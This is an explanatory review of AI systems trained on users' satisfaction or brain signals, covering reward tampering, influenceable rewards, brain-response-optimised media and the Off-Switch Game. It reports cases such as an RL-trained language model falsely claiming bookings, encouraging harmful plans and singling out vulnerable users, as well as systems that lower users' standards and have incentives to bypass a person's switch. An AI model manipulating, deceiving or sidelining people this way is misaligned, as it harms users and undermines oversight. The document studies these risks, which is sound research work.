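Suppose the developers decide that a user's satisfaction is good for the user, and build a decoder that reads it accurately. They still have a problem, because the system that learns from that satisfaction also influences it. A writing assistant can raise the reading by writing better, but also by changing the user or disturbing the sensor.

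### Three ways to a higher reading

The reward comes out of a chain:

$$r=D\big(M(u,e)\big),\qquad u=U(y,\theta)$$

Here y is what the system gives the person, such as a new draft. θ stands for everything in the person that affects their reaction to it, such as standards, beliefs and mood. Together they produce the internal state u. The instrument M records this state along with disturbances e, such as a clenched jaw, and the decoder D turns the recording into the reward r. Training favours anything that makes r larger:

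- Improving what the person cares about (y). The assistant writes a clearer paragraph.
- Changing the person (θ). The assistant praises weak paragraphs until the user expects less.
- Disturbing the measurement (e). The assistant adds jokes, because the movement of the user's face happens to push the decoder's output up.

An example with invented numbers can compare three ways of raising the reading. A user works with the assistant once a week for ten weeks. The reading is 50 plus the quality of the draft minus the user's standard. Quality and standard both start at 60. A better draft has a quality of 70. Praise lowers the user's standard by 4 points after each session, and jokes add 15 points to the reading without making the user any more satisfied.

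| What the assistant does | Reading in week 1 | Reading in week 10 | Ten-week total | Total by the user's original standard, without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes better drafts | 60 | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Writes the same drafts and lowers the user's standard | 50 | 86 | 680 | 500 |
| Writes the same drafts and adds jokes | 65 | 65 | 650 | 500 |

Lowering the user's standard raises the reading the most, although the drafts never improve. A better decoder would remove the 15 points for jokes, but not the gain from the lower standard, because the user really is more satisfied.

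Nobody has to program the assistant to do this, but the outcome depends heavily on how far ahead the rewards count. Over a single session, the better draft scores 60 and praise scores 50. The totals are equal after six weeks, and praise has the higher total from the seventh week on.

The same reward discourages teaching. If the assistant wrote better drafts but also taught the user to notice weak sentences, and this raised the user's standard by 1 point a week, its total would fall from 600 to 555. Lowering someone's standard is not always bad, since a perfectionist who cannot finish a letter may want that. The readings would look the same whether or not the person wanted the change.

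### Forced smiles and electrodes

In the 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI system with the goal of making people smile. While the system is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and puts electrodes into people's facial muscles to produce constant grins.

John Danaher's essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarises more examples from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the system can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the goal is to make people happy, it can put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on.

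A forced smile makes the measurement wrong, because the face shows happiness that the person does not feel. Electrodes in the pleasure centres change the person, so even a perfect decoder would detect pleasure, as it would with the drug in Hibbard and Yudkowsky's dispute.

Such a clever system would probably know what its programmers meant, but Bostrom argues that knowing this would not change its goal. Hibbard's fixed recogniser has the same problem. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think this argument assumes a style of AI that developers need not adopt. Their criticism is reasonable for a system that learns to follow instructions in ordinary language, but it is weaker here because a policy trained only on a decoder's output has no other goal.

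These examples also assume an enormously powerful system. In Danaher's account, it has a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, so nobody can stop it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, points out that the system's designers must first have succeeded in making "an unprecedentedly competent agent". Bostrom calls the examples in the talk "cartoon examples" and does not expect things to go wrong in these particular ways. A writing assistant has no electrodes or control over the world, but it needs only repeated use to lower a user's standard.

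### An adviser that nudges

Mitelut and colleagues simulated how a very small influence can add up. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that give the same average reward.

In the first version, a learning program only watches the person choose and estimates what each option is worth. One option pays 1 every time, and the others pay 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 1%. All four pay 1 on average, but the program ranked them best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively, because its estimates depend on recent luck. A single payment of 100 raises the estimate for the rarest option by about 10, and the estimate then takes about 22 more tries to fall back to 1. A program that recommends whatever looks best will therefore favour some options over others even when all are equally good.

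In the second version, the values the person places on the options change at random, which represents the ordinary influence of the world. The person still chose all four options about equally often.

Mitelut and colleagues then added a truthful adviser that has access to the person's values and no aims of its own. It recommends the option the person values most, which raises that option's value by 1/200 of the random influence. One option gradually became dominant. In the run they show, all of the person's reward came from that option, and the total was higher than without the adviser, so the adviser would have counted as a success if judged by the person's reward.

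Such a small nudge matters because random changes mostly cancel out. 10,000 random changes of size 1 typically add up to about 100, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. The adviser also keeps pushing whichever option is ahead.

Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies:

- An adviser that saw the person's values only at the start, and never updated its picture of them, slowed the loss of options but did not stop it. It presumably still raised the value of whatever it recommended.
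- A hard limit on how far the adviser could shift a value kept all the options in use. Mitelut and colleagues call this a "trivial result", because the limit rules out the problem by construction.

A more general proposal is for AI systems to score an action's effect on people's future options separately from its reward. The score would include a penalty whenever a goal becomes harder to reach, so that a large gain in one option could not hide the loss of others.

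The simulation shows that a system can narrow a person's choices without deception, bad intentions or mistakes about the person's values. It does not show how likely this is in real life, because the result depends on Mitelut and colleagues' assumptions. In the simulation, every recommendation makes an option more attractive, and the effect never fades. The simulated person doesn't get bored, resent the advice or hear a different opinion from a friend. Real people also narrow their options for good reasons, such as focusing on one instrument to learn it well.

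The simulation is milder than training on internal states in one respect, because the adviser learns nothing from its influence and narrows the person's choices only as a side effect. A system rewarded for the person's satisfaction would learn to repeat whatever influence raised that satisfaction.

When Mitelut made a similar argument in *Agency engineering*, several researchers replied that a truly aligned AI system would not change what people intend. Mitelut answered that people's intentions depend on the society around them, which widely used AI will change in any case. Nobody can yet say precisely which of these changes count as interference.

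### Which version of the person should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function, but their model has a separate one, R_θ, for each of the person's possible cognitive states θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change the person's cognitive state as well as the situation s.

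Designers then have to choose whose evaluation counts. One natural choice is to let the person judge each moment as they are at that moment:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Training on readings of a person's current state comes closest to it, especially when the reward is continuous, as Furman and colleagues propose.

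The paper's main example concerns Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he rates this −100 but becomes a believer, and believers rate each further exposure +100. The system's total is zero after two steps, and after three it is 100 points ahead of a system that left Bob alone. No policy is best for both the original Bob and the new one, because the original would never want the system to do this and the new one would always want it to continue.

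A more general theorem covers cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can get more reward per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period.

Shortening the system's planning period prevents influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, such as lowering a writer's standard over seven weeks, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and makes users distrust the recommendations later, and only a system that plans further ahead takes that distrust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. A system that plans only one step ahead is also less useful, for example as a tutor whose lessons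 show results a month later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a cost:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it invites even more influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds, or push them into a life they will dislike |
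| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only permitted policy |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
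| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only permitted policy |

The drawback of initial reward is the least obvious, since a system that ignores all later changes in a person might seem to have no reason to cause any. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write poetry and keep him writing, however unhappy he becomes.

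The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows how people's values change. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a student dreads mathematics lessons, at −100 each, but comes to love them after the first, at +100 each. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet most people would want the lessons to continue. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

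### What language models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives change how a language model behaves. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models. These simulated users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which took the place of sensor readings, and training made the approved kinds of answer more likely. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe.

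There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking assistance, the booking software failed, but the users could not see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice on risky actions, users were undecided, for example about trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users went ahead.
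- In political questions, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

Two of these cases show how a system can gain by changing the person. The booking assistant gave users a false belief, and the advice changed what they did. A perfect satisfaction decoder would not have prevented the lie about the booking, because users who think they have a ticket are sincerely pleased.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy users resistant. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while treating the others properly. Such a small group is enough because the model can still gain approval by treating it differently. In a simplified case where 98% of users approve only of careful answers and 2% only of harmful ones, giving everyone careful answers earns 98% approval, while giving each group the answers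 it prefers earns 100%. The model identified the vulnerable users from background information about each user, and it still did so when that information no longer described them as gullible.

The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues made ordinary safety data up to 75% of the training mix, but the model remained harmful in therapy talk. They also had a second AI model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in booking assistance the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which was harder to notice.

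Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the model's test scores were no worse than before training, as one would expect if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users.

The main weakness is that no real people took part. In the advice conversations, the simulated users always had a good experience after choosing the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiments don't confirm that long-term rewards are more dangerous. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues do cite some evidence from real people, a study in which RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators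 into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users can also exploit the feedback process. A small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users made a model spread false information to everyone. The paper also cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI as a sign that learning from user feedback can make models flatter people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. This distinction would be useful for systems trained on internal states, because a higher reading alone cannot show how the system raised it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure and detect manipulation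 that targets people's vulnerabilities.

### Whether inner signals are worse than ratings

Hibbard replied that the drug objection applies to anything a machine can observe, and his reply holds here too. Williams and colleagues found manipulation even when the only feedback was a thumbs-up, so replacing sensors with ratings would not remove the incentive to manipulate people. But inner signals differ from ratings in ways that affect how easily a system can exploit them.

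A person's internal states are involuntary. A user who notices that the assistant is flattering them can refuse to give a thumbs-up, even while enjoying the flattery. Training on a decoder that reads only the enjoyment would still reward the assistant, so the user loses a simple way of objecting.

Readings of a person's internal state can be continuous, as in Furman and colleagues' proposal. If the decoder is accurate enough, the system gets many more chances to learn which phrases raise the reading. This would speed up both honest improvement and manipulation.

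A system trained on readings from the person it is talking to could learn which tricks work on that person, and perhaps when they are tired or lonely. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on people in general.

Inner signals might, however, remove some errors that ratings contain. People may call a useless answer helpful out of politeness, or give false feedback on purpose, as in *LLM Hypnosis*. Deliberate false feedback would be harder to give if the system required a matching brain response. A sensor might also detect unease that a user is too embarrassed to mention, which could count against a pushy answer.

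These advantages mostly apply when what people report differs from what they feel, and after successful manipulation the two often match. The user with the false booking feels satisfied and says so, and the writer with lowered standards sincerely likes the weak draft. Better access to their feelings would confirm their reports without revealing what caused the feelings.

None of the experiments with brain or body signals described so far let a system learn from the same person for weeks, so there is no direct measurement of how much worse or better inner signals would be than behaviour. How the system is trained probably matters more than which signal it uses. With Donoso's main method, a model that knows nothing about the raters has little to gain from changing anyone's standards, as long as each answer is rewarded separately. It can still learn to please or mislead people in general. Furman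 and colleagues' closed loop is riskier because it can reward the system for changing the listener. A companion app that used star ratings for months would have a similar incentive, but its users could still choose to give it a low rating.

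## Experiments that design images and video to change brain responses

A system that gains by changing a person has to find outputs that cause the change. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how well software can do this when the goal is a particular brain response. Researchers had software search for images or videos that produce the response, usually using a model that predicts it. The model makes the search easier, but its predictions may be wrong, so the results have to be tested on people to confirm the effect.

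### Predicting a brain response without a scanner

The encoding model in Zhuang and colleagues' driving study, which predicted brain responses from images of the road, only had to distinguish strong responses from weak ones. TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026 with the post *Introducing TRIBE v2*, predicts fMRI activity across most of the brain. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works:

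1. The model receives a video, its soundtrack and a transcript of the speech. It can also manage with one or two of these.
2. Three existing AI models, one for each kind of input, turn the material into lists of numbers that describe its content, twice per second.
3. A neural network combines the lists over 100 seconds, so that earlier scenes can affect the prediction for later ones.
4. A last layer converts the result into a predicted fMRI signal for every second, at 20,484 points on the brain's surface and in eight deeper regions.

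The dataset contained more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 people. The training data, about 450 hours, came from only 25 of them, including four who had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* in the scanner. The recordings of the other 695 people were used to test the model. The model's last layer has separate settings for each of the 25 people, but for a tenth of the training the model was trained without them so that it also learned to predict how a typical person responds.

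The best test results came from 176 people who watched film clips in an especially strong scanner. The correlation between the model's predictions and the group's average response was near 0.4, about twice the correlation between the median participant's recording and that average. The model is therefore a better guide to how people usually respond to a clip than a scan of one volunteer, partly because a single scan is noisy.

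To predict a particular new person's brain responses, d'Ascoli and colleagues adapted the model with up to an hour of that person's recordings. It then did two to four times as well as a simpler model trained on that person alone. Predictions were two to three times less accurate for the deeper regions than for the surface. The deeper regions include the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum that researchers most often link to reward.

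### Using the prediction as a reward

A predicted response can take the place of a recorded one in the reward:

$$r(y)=\sum_j w_j\,E_j(y)$$

Here y is a video, E_j(y) is the predicted response in region j, and the designers choose the weights w_j. A positive weight rewards videos that raise a region's activity, and a negative weight rewards videos that lower it. Meta has put TRIBE v2 online, so anyone with suitable computers can score a video this way without recruiting volunteers.

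A search for videos with high predicted responses also finds videos for which the prediction is too high, as happens with a reward model in RLHF. Suppose that predicted and real responses correlate at 0.4 across a set of 1,000 videos. The video with the highest prediction will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average prediction. Its real response will on average be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average response, so more than half of the apparent gain is error. The error could be larger for artificial videos, which may differ from anything in the training data.

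Researchers usually judge encoding models by how well they predict new recordings, as *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) points out. That test does not show whether a picture predicted to produce a very high response will actually do so.

### Pictures designed for particular brain regions

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes an experiment that showed people in a scanner pictures optimised for five visual regions of the brain. Four of the five regions responded more to the pictures made for them than to pictures made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in the regions that respond to bodies, faces and scenes for one participant, but only in the face region for another.

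*NeuroVolve* (2025) tailors pictures to one person. It changes an existing picture step by step, using an encoding model of that person's brain to predict the effect. Users can ask for more or less activity in a region, or for particular levels in several regions at once.

### A loop with live EEG

Both of these methods search with a model's predictions instead of live recordings. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, let people's brain responses guide the search as it happened. Ten people with an average age of 21 took part, wearing caps with 59 electrodes. The main task went like this:

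1. The participant spends a minute memorising a target picture.
2. The system shows other pictures for five seconds each and records the EEG.
3. A decoder turns each recording into numbers that describe what the person was looking at. The system compares these with the numbers for the target, and the similarity is the reward.
4. The system keeps the pictures with the highest rewards and mixes their features, and an image generator makes new pictures from the mixture. Nobody can calculate how a small change to a picture would alter the EEG, so a simple statistical model estimates this from the rewards so far.
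5. The participant looks at the new pictures, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

Participants also rated each picture's similarity to the target, but the system did not use these ratings. The ratings rose over the ten rounds and correlated with the similarity the system calculated from the EEG. The correlations cover only six people because Li and colleagues excluded four for poor recordings. They did not document the criterion for exclusion. They compared guided pictures with unguided ones only in simulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in the live task came from the EEG guidance.

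In the simulations, the researchers replaced the participant with a model that predicts EEG. After ten rounds, the similarity between the predicted and target EEG was 0.546 with guidance and 0.524 without. Guidance had a much larger effect on the pictures, whose similarity to the target picture was 0.71 with guidance and 0.57 without. When the researchers used the target picture itself as the guide, the EEG similarity was 0.544.

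The system could also complete the matching task without changing anyone's opinion of the pictures. Someone who looks at a boat has a brain response similar to the one they had to an earlier boat, so the system only needed to find a boat. This shows that EEG can guide a search for pictures, which is useful.

A second task came closer to changing an internal state. The system tried to make people feel better by showing them pictures for two seconds each, some of them from standard collections of emotional images. Participants rated their feelings from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 in ten rounds. The system used these ratings as its reward and did not use the EEG, so the study's only result about feelings came from self-reports.

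### Videos evolved for chosen brain regions

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the search from pictures to two-second videos. Each candidate is a written prompt that combines options for features such as the subject, mood, lighting and camera movement. A video generator turns the prompt into a clip, and an encoding model predicts how strongly a chosen brain region would respond. The software takes the best 30% of a group of 20 prompts, swaps options between them, changes some options at random, and tests the new prompts. To save time, it first searches for a good still picture in 400 attempts, then for the best way to animate it in another 200.

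The results fit what neuroscientists already know. The software produced faces for a region that responds to faces, landscapes and rooms for one that responds to scenes, and people interacting for one involved in social perception. In one test, it was given a starting picture of two plasticine discs and could choose only what happened next. The discs grew face-like features and moved in coordination when the software targeted the social region, but mostly slid and swung when it targeted a motion region.

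On average, the predicted responses were higher than those for 99.8% of clips in a large collection of natural videos, and higher than those for about 96% of the videos that researchers had made by hand to activate such regions. These figures are predictions from the same encoding model that selected the videos, so any model error that the search exploited would raise them. Tang and colleagues say that the videos still need testing in people. The face region would probably respond to a video of a face, but it is far less certain that it would respond more strongly than to almost any natural video.

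### Videos that are easier to remember

In *From Seeing to Remembering* (November 2026), Dang, He and colleagues wanted to affect what people remember. They used TRIBE v2 to predict the response to a video in 200 regions of the brain's surface, averaged each region's response over time, and took a weighted sum of the averages. They fitted the weights to videos for which earlier researchers had measured how well people remembered them, rather than choosing target regions as Tang and colleagues did. For 297 videos not used in the fitting, this score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's actual memory.

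Their system, MemCrafter, then improves a video over 20 rounds. In each round, a generator makes a five-second clip, and an AI agent receives the memory score and each region's contribution to it. The agent rewrites the prompt, while another agent checks that the clip still shows what the user asked for. A request for a fox leaping through snow turned into a close-up of the fox plunging face-first into a drift. Close-ups and sudden movement tended to raise the score.

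Over 100 prompts, the average score rose from 0.76 for the generator alone to 0.91 with MemCrafter. The score from a separate memorability model, which had not guided the search, rose from 0.85 to 0.87. The two scales may not be comparable, but one would expect the optimised score to rise much more than the other if part of its gain is error.

Dang and colleagues tested the effect in people. Thirty participants watched a long stream of clips and pressed a key when they recognised a repeat, which came after 45 to 97 other clips. They recognised 85% of MemCrafter's videos and 77% of those from Seedance-2.5, a commercial generator instructed to make memorable videos. The researchers didn't scan participants' brains, so it isn't known whether the videos changed brain activity in the predicted way.

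The experiment also can't show that predicting brain activity was necessary. The two sets of videos came from different generators, and MemCrafter had 20 attempts at each video. Removing the information about brain regions lowered the results, but only on MemCrafter's own score. The experiment didn't include the same 20 rounds with an ordinary memorability model in place of TRIBE v2. Like the predicted gaze in Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' study, a predicted brain response adds no new information about the viewer, so it can help only if the brain recordings taught the model which features of a video matter.

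### Predicted brain activity and replayed moments

Real brain recordings have sometimes predicted what large numbers of people will do. Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported in 2012 that activity in the nucleus accumbens and related reward regions predicted which songs became popular. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky and colleagues reported a similar result for the success of crowdfunding projects. The recordings came from small groups, but they predicted these outcomes better than what people said they liked. If predicted brain activity could do the same, a company could test its videos without showing them to anyone.

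In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, Sahu and Pandey tested this in July 2026 and found no such effect. They used TRIBE v2 to predict the brain's response to the first minute of 48 popular YouTube videos, including music, comedy, talks and lessons. They combined the predictions for all 20,484 points on the brain's surface into one number per second for the overall strength of the response. Viewers often replay the opening of a video whatever it contains, so the researchers removed the general trend over time from both this curve and YouTube's "most replayed" graph before comparing them.

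| Signal | Average correlation with replays |
|---|---|
| Predicted response, whole surface | 0.06 |
| Predicted response, ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 0.09 |
| Loudness of the soundtrack | 0.04 |
| Amount of motion in the picture | −0.06 |

The whole-surface result was not clearly different from zero or from the result for loudness. The graphs were consistent enough across replays for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.9, so poor data alone does not explain the result. With 48 videos, Sahu and Pandey could rule out a correlation above roughly 0.14, but not a smaller one.

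A more flexible method learned the usual shape of a replay graph but nothing about the particular video. They trained a model to predict replays from the detailed pattern of predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen. A forecast that ignored the brain and used the average replay curve of the other videos did just as well. After a stricter correction for time, the trained model's forecasts correlated at 0.14 with replays of the right video and 0.15 with replays of the wrong ones. Anyone who trains a system on replays could mistake learning this usual shape for predicting how people replay a particular video.

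Sahu and Pandey's main explanation is that a model trained to predict the typical response averages out whatever is specific to a person or a moment. They found a faint video-specific signal in the visual features that TRIBE v2 takes as input, but not in the brain activity it predicts from them. Their explanation is less convincing for individual people, because a replay graph is itself an average over many viewers. They also built separate encoding models for four people and checked whether viewers replayed the moments when the four predicted responses were most alike. An earlier study with real recordings had linked this kind of similarity to audience preferences, but here its correlation with replays was −0.04.

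Another explanation is that the predictions covered only the brain's surface, so they left out the nucleus accumbens, whose activity had forecast the success of songs and crowdfunding projects. The full TRIBE v2 model described by d'Ascoli and colleagues covers it, though its predictions for deep regions are much weaker. The song and crowdfunding studies also had an easier task, because they averaged the response to each whole item and compared items with one another, rather than picking out ten seconds within a video. Sahu and Pandey also compared whole videos by views and likes and again found nothing, but all 48 were already popular, so there was little difference in success to detect.

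### From a brain response to a choice

None of the effects above is a change in a belief, a wish or a choice. Researchers can best control the brain's visual regions, whose activity mostly depends on what is on the screen. A video of a face activates the face region whether or not the viewer trusts the speaker. TRIBE v2 also models the brain as a passive observer, as d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge. It predicts the brain's response to a scene and has no component that weighs options or acts.

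Modest correlations at each stage can combine into a much weaker one overall. Suppose predicted brain responses correlate at 0.4 with real ones, and the real responses correlate at 0.3 with a choice. If the predictions are related to the choice only through the real responses, they correlate with it at 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Sahu and Pandey's study could not have ruled out an effect of this size, which might matter to a company with a billion viewers.

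Brain activity can also forecast a choice without causing it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens may forecast a hit because people enjoy the song. If a system found another sound that produced the same activity, that sound would not necessarily sell the song. The forecasting studies only observed responses to existing songs and projects, so they do not show whether producing the activity would change people's choices.

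A video platform that wants more replays has little need for a brain model, because it can train on replays. Thumbs-up feedback was enough for Williams and colleagues' language models to learn to talk simulated users into risky decisions. Predicted brain responses would be more useful for material nobody has seen yet, such as an advertisement before its release, and Dang and colleagues name advertising as one use for their method. The best evidence for that use is that viewers recognised about eight more videos in every hundred, but a viewer can remember an advertisement without wanting the product.

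## Asking the person, consent and legal limits

The better an AI system can predict how people will react, the less it gains by asking them. Suppose the writing assistant has finished a user's letter. It could wait for the user to approve it before sending it, or it could rely on a brain reading taken while the user looked at the draft.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine that aims at a person's benefit should let that person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action without knowing what it would be worth to the person. It can act at once and bypass the person. It can announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. If U is the action's value to the person, and π(U) is the probability that the person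 lets it go ahead, the gain from waiting is:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A robot's gain from asking a person before it acts is the expected value of asking minus the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always answers correctly, this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

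Suppose sending the letter is worth +10 if the user wants it sent and −10 if not, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants it sent. Sending it without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 on average, a gain of 4, because the user can stop an unwanted letter, which makes that outcome worth 0 instead of −10.

Now suppose the assistant also has a favourable brain reading, and its developers believe such readings are 95% accurate. Of every 100 letters, the user wants 60 sent, and 57 of those get a favourable reading. So do 2 of the 40 unwanted ones. Only 2 in 59 favourable readings are wrong, which leaves little for a question to correct:

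| What the assistant has | Chance that the user wants the letter sent | Value of sending it unasked | Value of asking first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A favourable reading, 95% accurate | 97% | 9.32 | 9.66 | 0.34 |
| A favourable reading, 78% accurate | 84% | 6.83 | 8.42 | 1.58 |

If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 for interrupting the user, an assistant built to assume the 95% accuracy will stop asking after favourable readings. If the true accuracy is 78%, each skipped question loses 1.58 on average to avoid a penalty of 0.5. With these numbers, the assistant stops asking once its developers believe the accuracy is above about 93%, whether or not they are right. Even 78% is generous for current technology, because the EEG decoder that reached it detected moral salience and could not tell agreement from disagreement.

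These calculations assume that the user always answers correctly, but some users are unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In the letter example, asking helps only if the user would answer wrongly less often than the assistant would be wrong to send the letter. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten and the assistant has no reading, asking is still worth 3. After a favourable reading that the assistant believes is 95% accurate, it expects asking the same user to lose 0.66, even with no penalty for asking. If the reading is really 78% accurate, asking would have gained 0.58.

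One objection to machines that always obey is that people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that a robot that infers such people's preferences from their orders as well as possible, and then acts on them, does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys. In the long run, its advantage is greatest with people who make many mistakes, although it learns their preferences more slowly.

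The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of people. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant factors to the model does less harm, because the robot becomes more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys. A system that learns only from satisfaction has the more dangerous kind of model, which leaves out things people care about. It cannot represent loyalty, for example, so if a user is pleased with a letter but holds it back out of loyalty to a friend, the system may treat the refusal as a mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

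Questions would still be useful even if an AI system could read someone's wishes perfectly, because people also know things about the world. The user may like the letter but have heard an hour ago that the recipient has left the company. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such differences in knowledge. An AI system has no incentive to defer if it knows everything the person knows, and always has one if the person knows everything it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information or the system less can sometimes make the system defer less. Developers therefore can't assume that a weaker decoder will always make a system more cautious.

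In the original game, the robot can learn about its objective only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself. Brain readings would be another source of information, so they could create this incentive.

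The argument for asking the person also depends on the system treating the reading as evidence about what they want, as in the 2023 proposal for learning from internal states. A system whose only goal is a high reading has no uncertainty about its goal, so it would ask a question only if asking raised the reading. It would also have no reason to accept a "no" that lowered the reading.

### Predicting a choice before the person is aware of it

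Mitelut and colleagues ask what agency people would have left if a machine could predict their choices before they were aware of them. Besides the fMRI studies described earlier, they cite the readiness potential, a slow change in EEG voltage that builds up before a voluntary movement. In the best-known experiment, by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, people watched a clock, flexed a wrist when they felt like it and noted when they felt the urge. By their reports, the urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it, according to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*. On one interpretation, the brain had decided about 350 milliseconds before the person knew.

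There are good reasons to doubt this. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to flex a finger or wrist before the signal began, since that was the task. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded that the choice to take part in the experiment triggered the early activity in a brain region involved in planning. The activity therefore fulfilled a choice the person had already made.

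The readiness potential may reflect random fluctuations in brain activity rather than a decision. On this account, the fluctuations add up, and a movement begins when the total crosses a threshold. Researchers who average brain activity over the seconds before many movements would then see a steady rise, because they have selected only the times when the total was about to cross the threshold. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* cautions that the evidence for random fluctuations is so far only indirect.

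Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the readiness potential accompanies a conscious intention to move. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they felt like it. In roughly half the trials, a tone sounded at a random moment, and the students had to hold still and report whether they had already been preparing to move. The main analysis covered the 20 students with a visible readiness potential. Before the tone, the signal was no stronger when they reported preparing than when they did not. It built up only in trials where they failed to stop in time. When the researchers combined those trials with the others, a link between the signal and awareness appeared, which may explain why earlier studies found one. Reports of preparing did coincide with a change in a faster brain rhythm shortly before the tone.

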